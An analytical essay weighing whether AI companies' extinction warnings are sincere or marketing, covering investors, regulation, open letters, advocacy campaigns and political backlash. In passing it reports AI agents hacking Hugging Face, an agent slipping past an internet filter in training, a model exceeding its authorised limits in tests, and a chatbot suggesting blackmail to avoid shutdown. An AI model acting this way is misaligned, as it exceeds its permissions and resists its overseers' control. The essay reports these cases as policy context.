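Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he doesn't doubt that people like Jacob Coxon mean what they say. Like Serazio, Seymour thinks a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's power. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the same point in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch. According to Talking Points Memo, venture capitalists might respond to such claims because a small share of their bets grow enormously and pay for the rest, and they are afraid of missing the next one. Founders therefore have reason to promise upheaval.

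*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises of abundance and threats of extinction both sustain excitement about AGI by making it seem close and important. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but the paper theorizes that this "deep hype" has lasted longer because people disagree about what AGI is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would earn money. No single disappointment can therefore discredit AGI, and companies can keep raising money for it.

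The theory rests on selected statements by AI leaders. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't compare how much companies raised when they frightened investors and when they didn't, so the paper can't show that fear brought in any money. The theory also treats both hopeful and fearful statements as hype, so little evidence could count against it. Some recent warnings do have dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By September 2027, people should be able to judge whether that was reasonable.

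A company can also look powerful without frightening anyone. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei cited the same development as a reason to slow down. Google then released four models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. That companies spend so much money on advertisements like these gives some reason to doubt that talk of extinction sells AI.

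To call a warning "hype" is to assume that the danger is exaggerated. James Lewis assumes this openly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an older essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He asks why people predict extinction and sets aside whether they are right, "since they are not". Seymour argues for the assumption. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his account, researchers start by describing the model's behaviour as if it had goals and end up treating those goals as causes, which could then produce new goals such as self-preservation. This is a useful caution about vocabulary, but it doesn't remove the danger. Wiener's bottle factory had no inner life, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not "goals" is the right word for what drove them.

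Companies can also profit through regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules to its own advantage. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Ng complains that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release models for anyone to download. The French outlet Blast combines this with the investor argument, saying that a deliberately vague risk attracts money and lets the largest companies write the rules.

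Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this charge against Amodei's November essay. He said that rules for companies with many lawyers would let those companies, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, "close the club behind them". He also said that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would hold the off switch.

The proposals in that essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), only partly fit the accusation. They cover companies at or near the frontier, so small firms that build products on existing models would be exempt. But they would also restrict Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees, and that the authorities could stop a company from using a dangerous model even internally. After training a much more capable model, a company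 would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and people could still sue a careless company even if it had followed the rules. A company that wanted protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

But a waiting period that slows everyone equally also preserves the leader's advantage, and new frontier companies would have to pay for compliance before they had much revenue. Anthropic has also supported weaker rules. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted, under which regulators could block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo is unfair to present this as permission to kill 50 people, because a threshold for emergency powers doesn't legalise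 everything below it. But a high threshold does leave more decisions to the company.

Anthropic confirms that concern about safety helps it recruit. Amodei writes that many of the people it has hired chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, likes the idea. But he notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in may praise a practice they don't care about, which would give rival companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. Still, employees are harder to fool than investors, because they can see whether the company does what it says.

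A warning about AI can also give a company an excuse to build it. Seymour argues that fear of AI justifies building it, because conscientious people can say that someone worse will otherwise build it first. Coxon said much the same about his former colleagues. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to win. He told Axios that this attitude could involve "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

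Anyone who sincerely argues that they race only because others do should want an agreement that slows everyone. Amodei partly passes this test. He supports coordination between companies and between governments, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. Coxon is more hopeful about agreements. He thinks the Hugging Face attack has made an agreement between American laboratories easier to reach, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

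Warnings can bring these benefits without anyone planning it. Ng has watched people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, they feel obliged to stay consistent with it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball suggests something similar about executives. He says the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the men now seem to believe it. If Ng and Ball are right, a person's fear could be sincere and still come partly from the rewards for expressing it. Ng says any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

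### Warnings that hurt the industry

Noah Smith's objection that fear is terrible marketing has some support in the industry's own press. Talking Points Memo summarises a Puck article that blames AI's public relations problems partly on executives who spent years saying that their product would take half the population's jobs and might cause extinction. The article also calls these statements an investment strategy. Both could be true, because the prospect of a company replacing much of the workforce may attract investors while alarming voters who expect to be among those replaced.

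The benefits and harms of these warnings may also fall on different companies. A laboratory that attracts money by describing its technology as dangerous keeps that money, while public hostility affects every AI company, including those that issued no warnings. A company could therefore gain from frightening people even if the warnings hurt the industry as a whole, so that harm doesn't show that the warnings were sincere.

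Distrust of the industry may have weakened the warnings. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) says some people took Coxon's resignation for a publicity stunt, and concludes that the public deeply distrusts everyone in the industry. Coxon seems to have expected this suspicion, since he denied in his resignation post that it was a stunt.

### Checking the record

If the warnings are mainly marketing, they should follow a different pattern from warnings that people mean.

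| | If they are marketing | If they are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They start with the company and get louder when it needs money | They are older than the company and get louder when the evidence gets worse |
| In private | Executives are calmer than they sound in public | Executives are at least as worried as they sound |
| People with no stake | Few share the fear | Many share it |
| Caution that costs money | Rare, unless an incident forces it | Sometimes happens without an incident |

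Scott Alexander makes a good case from timing that the warnings are sincere. His Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, when Amodei did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in it. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

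Alexander concludes that the marketing and regulatory-capture stories are "clearly false". His evidence refutes the idea that these men invented the fear to sell a product, but they could still choose when to repeat it and what to ask for. In the same 2015 statement, Altman said that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". By the end of that year he had his own company, which he presumably counted among the good guys.

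Amodei's timing in 2026 fits both accounts. In January he described serious risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) but told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. He didn't call for slower progress until he published an essay on September 12. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But Anthropic had also filed a confidential draft of the documents it needed to sell shares, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Coxon's post had also made the subject impossible to avoid four days before the essay.

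OpenAI's delay of its share sale is harder to explain as salesmanship. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that Altman called a sale in 2026 inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Observers had expected the sale to raise at least $60 billion. If the warnings were meant to raise the share price, OpenAI did not use them to sell shares that year. Globes acknowledges that the company might have planned the delay anyway.

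There is less evidence about what executives say in private. Coxon wrote that many of them choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". This is one person's account, but he had done research at the two companies for three years, and it agrees with what Sun heard in her off-the-record interviews. Alexander also cites a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. So at least one executive was arguing for caution in private, while at least one other was thinking about money.

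A company also has to be careful about what it says in a prospectus, because a false statement there can have legal consequences. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, said that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Tech Trenches' hostile essay *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this and finds it suspicious that the company told investors about a risk and told everyone else about its leadership on safety. But if danger attracts investors, one would expect a prospectus to emphasize it more. Lawyers insist on listing every conceivable risk, though, so the passage doesn't show what investors thought.

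Alexander also lists people who share the fear but have no company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and Bengio began campaigning the same year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. These cases seriously weaken the claim that the companies created the fear. They don't show that everyone reached it independently, since Christiano had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI and belongs to the small community whose members often rely on each other's judgement. People at nonprofits can also gain donations, attention and influence from a frightening forecast, though they can't usually get rich from it.

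### What individuals gave up

A costly signal is an act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who does not mean what they say, so it is evidence of sincerity. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good example. He had worked there for four months, and employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. If Coxon had wanted only money, he could have waited two months and then resigned with the same warning.

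Coxon still has a financial interest in AI because he owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise the price of those shares. He also gained fame, and his post drew more than 115 million views. He could not have counted on that, because many people who resign in protest get little attention.

His sacrifice shows that he believes what he said. It is weaker evidence about what the executives believe, because they and thousands of their employees stayed. Mills reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he was worried about what pressure would make it do later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a similar risk. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

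*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who kept his job leading alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet for solving the problem. If the statement was officially sanctioned, as Seymour describes it, it was an unusual way to market the company. Ng says one reason to spread fear is so that you can claim your own product, unlike a competitor's, will be safe, and Hubinger said in effect that Anthropic's might not be.

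### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. After an agent got past an internet filter during training in September, the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

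These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot of money, but incidents and bad test results had forced most of them. A company that cared only about profit would also hesitate to continue after its agents had broken into another business, because it could face lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. It might hold back a model that takes unauthorised actions, since few customers would want it.

How much an action reveals about a company's sincerity depends on how likely an insincere company would be to do the same. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or interested only in profit. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of profit-seeking ones would pause after an incident, a pause should raise the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If 30% of sincere companies but only 5% of profit-seeking ones would delay a model without an incident,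 a delay should raise it from 50% to about 86%. A voluntary delay could therefore be much better evidence of sincerity than a forced one.

Anthropic's delay appears to be voluntary. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. UA.News quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

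Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. The delay made news on November 30, in articles such as Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something, given the legal risk of lying to investors. But Anthropic kept releasing the products that earn it money, including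 Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before it sold shares. It has since held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides which work counts as safety. Anthropic gives up much less this way than it would under the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei wants the law to require, though waiting that long would be risky for one company if its rivals did not.

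Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning despite the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock on the same day. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Mynavi News attributes this to a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own to improve security, and that Claude had made the work faster. So the essay did advertise Claude, whether or not he intended it to. But the claim that worried investors in those companies was about writing ordinary software, and he could have made it without mentioning any danger.

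These objections make it more likely that a profit-seeking company would also announce a delay. In the invented example, if 20% of such companies would announce a delay that nobody could check and that investors might like, the probability that the company is sincere rises only to 60%, as it did after the forced pause. Embedded evaluators could make future delays better evidence of sincerity if they confirmed the original schedule and how the company used the extra time. Anthropic says it has started working with such evaluators.

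The longer record is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This strongly supports the critics, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping would let a rival get ahead. Yet Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February until June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

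Caution has not stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from becoming large businesses. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. People can pursue this kind of growth and still sincerely fear AI, especially if they believe they must stay at the frontier to have any influence. But growth also gives investors more to lose if a company slows down, and more reason to press executives not to. A company's contracts, its shareholders and the law may therefore be a better guide to what it will do than its executives' private beliefs.

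### Who profits from optimism

Hopeful forecasts also raise money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, which it had said would increase abundance and speed up the global economy. Belsunces Gonçalves says venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and help people colonise the galaxy. Such a forecast could convince an investor that AGI will be worth a fortune at least as easily as a warning about extinction could.

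Opponents of regulation have obvious interests too. Le Pogam runs an AI start-up, and rules for advanced models could raise his costs or restrict what he can build on. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI companies. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Ng says openly that he strongly favours open source, which some safety rules would restrict. Like the people who give warnings, most of them probably believe what they say, and LeCun may well have founded his company because he was already convinced that current methods were wrong.

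Private statements give more reason to doubt public optimism than public warnings. Coxon and Sun both describe people who sound more hopeful in public than in private, whereas the marketing account predicts that they would sound more fearful in public. If insiders adjust what they say to suit their employers, they seem to do so mostly by sounding less worried. This evidence is about people at the laboratories, and there is no comparable evidence about investors such as Andreessen.

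Optimists do have allies with no financial stake in AI companies. Many economists doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment, and many academics think the danger of extinction is exaggerated. But most of these academics don't expect the abundance that investors promise either, so they agree with accelerationists only about the danger.

It is also hard to find a costly signal of optimism about safety. An investor who puts $100 million into AI is betting that AI will be profitable. The bet is weak evidence that the investor thinks AI is safe, because the investor could lose at most $100 million in a disaster, and other people would bear the rest of the harm. Even an investor who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe would find the investment financially attractive if the other 90% brought a tenfold return.

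A better signal would be to accept full legal responsibility for any catastrophe one's models cause, and to buy enough insurance to pay for it. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is practically zero should expect this to cost very little. Amodei's proposal to keep existing liability law is a small step toward this. But an optimist who refused wouldn't necessarily be hiding fear, because companies also spend a great deal on lawsuits they win.

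## How the stories reach the press, the public and politics

For years, people who worried about AI catastrophe tried to persuade researchers, donors and officials, and mostly ignored everyone else. Between 2023 and 2026 they turned to the public with open letters, online videos and street protests. Their stories changed as journalists, video makers and politicians retold them.

### Open letters

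Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign it, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. That May, the heads of the major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't call for any restrictions. They were evidently more willing to agree that their product might cause human extinction than to stop developing it for six months, though someone could consistently fear extinction and think a short pause useless.

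In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed.

Employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On launch day, 1,134 employees had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.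 Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow automated research, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they disagreed about much else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

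In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz admires the wording that let both men sign. The letter separates preparing to act from acting, uses "pace" where earlier campaigns used "pause", and doesn't spell out the existential threats. It is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not of how many expect a catastrophe.

### From letter to headline

CNN's headline was blunter. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Hadas Gold (2026) quoted the request accurately but opened by saying the employees were urging the government to slow AI down. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". Fortune (2026) described the letter more accurately, as careful and slightly vague.

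The stronger version had some basis, since Sam Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. But anyone who read only the CNN headline would think a thousand insiders had made a demand that they had carefully avoided.

Coverage escalated faster in 2023. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained that the debate had moved in a few days from a six-month pause to a TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed airstrikes on a "rogue datacenter". She accused prestigious newspapers of scaremongering that used to belong in tabloids. Writers hostile to these stories can also make them more extreme. Weiss-Blatt summarized Yudkowsky's position as "data centers should be bombed", leaving out the word "rogue".

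Extinction nevertheless made up a small part of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted a sample of coverage of AI's negative effects by type of risk. In North America, 50.9% concerned societal risks, 32.9% legal risks and rights, and 6.7% existential risks. Europe's share for existential risks, 9.0%, was among the highest. The categories evidently overlap, because North America's shares across all of them add up to more than 100%. The study predates the alarms of 2026, and a simple count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had pushed other harms out of the news.

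### Paying for videos

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got a total of just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that 1.8 million people watched, though Green leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

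The Frame Fellowship trains people who already make videos. About a dozen of them spent eight weeks on the programme in early 2026 and had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah, whose audience is about 70% women, posts mostly about AI and work.

At the closing event in Berkeley, the fellows got advice on holding an audience. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a research nonprofit, warned them that nobody outside the field understands terms like "recursive self-improvement". He tells strangers in bars, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep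 in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views.

In July nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, the rationalists' usual venue in Berkeley, for a month-long bootcamp called "Plz Don't Kill Us". MIRI paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the fellows lived there rent-free but had to post a video every day or leave. They could post about anything, because the organisers mainly wanted to find creators whose audiences would trust them, and to be able to call on those creators later.

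The results were mixed. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers for fashion and make-up, made a video about the Hugging Face attack. A science communicator got more than 6 million views for correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. Most fellows didn't go viral, and the bootcamp's most popular video was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend.

One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage videos that argued against existential risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and saw none that did. Fernandez acknowledged that fellows have an incentive to agree with organisers they think are cool. The fellows may also have found the arguments convincing, or applied because they already agreed.

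Marc Andreessen called the project "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators a couple of weeks earlier. One of the Berkeley fellows conceded that what they were doing "does fit the technical definition" of manufacturing a grassroots movement. Transformer's publisher runs the Tarbell fellowships for journalists, so Transformer is not a neutral observer here. Viewers have good reason to want to know who paid for the videos, though none of this makes the videos wrong.

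A long event can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But the attendees were already worried and had chosen to spend an evening on the book, so a 15-second video will probably have much less effect on someone scrolling past.

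### Jobs and extinction on the street

On a Saturday in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes them as mostly men and very earnest, with signs that only insiders would understand. AI-generated coverage of the event showed a dense crowd around a woman with a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which was closer to what most people would expect from an AI protest.

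In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted in a forum run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". That may explain the suspect's actions, but it doesn't explain why many people on Instagram cheered. Transformer attributed their reaction to anger at powerful executives, and found that people in AI safety were quick to condemn the violence.

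By July, Stop the AI Race, the group behind the March protest, could get hundreds of people to march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher and Frame fellow who had gone on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. The marchers wanted companies to stop training new models and governments to sign a treaty. Some carried posters from the Berkeley bootcamp, including "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

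That month Google employees also rallied outside their headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*. More than 4,500 had signed a petition for guaranteed severance pay, voluntary exit packages and other protections against layoffs.

A person can have both fears, as the laid-off copywriter Hunter Glenn did, but the two sets of demands hardly overlap. Google could guarantee everyone severance pay and keep building more powerful models as fast as before. A treaty against training such models would still let employers replace people with existing models.

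### Why the public hears a different story

The safety movement had deliberately avoided the public because its members feared that attention to superintelligence would start a race to build it. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI. But when a 2024 survey asked 17 AI safety experts about the movement's mistakes, one of their main complaints was that it was too insular. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI.

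Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants to campaign on jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He says the problems in all four areas come from a set of unaccountable investors and executives who are trying to concentrate power in their companies. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says the movement has to take "side roads" to reach its destination.

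This changes who is to blame. In MIRI's story, nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, so a kind and careful company could kill everyone as surely as a greedy one. McCoy's story is about who has power. If researchers solved the control problem, MIRI's main fear would largely disappear, but the danger McCoy describes could grow, because the billionaires would own machines that reliably obeyed them.

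The public version of the story also needs someone to oppose. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, thinks the Berkeley bootcamp can reach only people who already agree with it, because its organisers offer no moral argument. The left might respond to the claim that billionaires are evil, and the right to the claim that AI weakens the family. But the organisers are mostly libertarians who like markets and technology, and their message gives people no one to oppose.

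The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the movement should protect its reputation for expertise rather than become a mass movement. He worries that a broad campaign will drop the issue of extinction to keep its allies, and that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, can be bad policy. McCoy replies that Congress will pass legislation on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will decide what is in it.

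McCoy also doubted that talk of extinction could get hundreds of people to a protest. A few months later hundreds marched for a treaty, though layoffs in the technology industry had presumably helped. A declaration that the Future of Life Institute promotes gives some support to Leicht's worry. Unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have endorsed it, and its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". People who fear extinction and people who have never thought about it can support both priorities.

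Simple language also carries risks. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

### Washington's answer

Opponents of regulation are well funded. Investors and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend less than 1% of that per year on online content, but this is only one of the movement's many expenses. Anthropic also funds political groups that favour regulation.

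Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology call the safety community "doomers" and say it wants rules that would favour Anthropic. It has never been clear who counts as a doomer. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether he was one if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would damage democracy. Weiss-Blatt decided that he wasn't. Her criteria included inventing scenarios, having no evidence for them and asking for money. Calling someone a doomer by that definition dismisses their warnings as unfounded before anyone has looked at the evidence.

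In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development, the administration joined the attacks on AI safety. On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026) collects these attacks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* and reports the official argument that caution would let China win.

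They continued for weeks. According to Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026), an account linked to the department declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Ashley Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that Trump's allies were making Amodei the face of "doomerism". Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, though many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

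The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, at first took the department's post for satire. He writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the movement's concern with AI is what angered the administration. In a second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) points to donations that charity evaluators expect to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of the movement's charity, but neither it nor the insult about shrimp bears on whether AI is dangerous.

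Effective altruism was a convenient target because it had few supporters in either party. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) attacked it from the left in the same weeks and considered its other excesses far worse than its alarm about AI.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further, alleging a premeditated campaign that exploited the July letter, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. The student paper documents real connections. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Guidelight's leaders include Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories in 2017 and has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. The paper also notes that two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure had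 accepted donations from Anthropic.

The connections show that people who agree with one another worked together, as they do on most open letters. The nonprofits' role was already public, because The Decoder reported it when the letter came out. The campaign got its force from an attack by OpenAI's agents, which effective altruists did not arrange.

The hostility doesn't seem to have crushed the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in November that people were now curious about it, and that "we're on an up right now". The administration's actions were also more mixed than its slogans. By November Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. Yet the federal centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according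 to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics describe both the attack on effective altruism and the warnings about AI as distractions. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that some critics think the attack distracts from growing public concern about AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept, argues that whatever tech executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does through surveillance, war and data centres. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

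The timing has other explanations, including the Hugging Face attack. Lennard's own evidence also weakens her claim that warnings about extinction distract the public. If opposition to data centres grew during three years of well-publicised warnings, they can't have distracted people very much.

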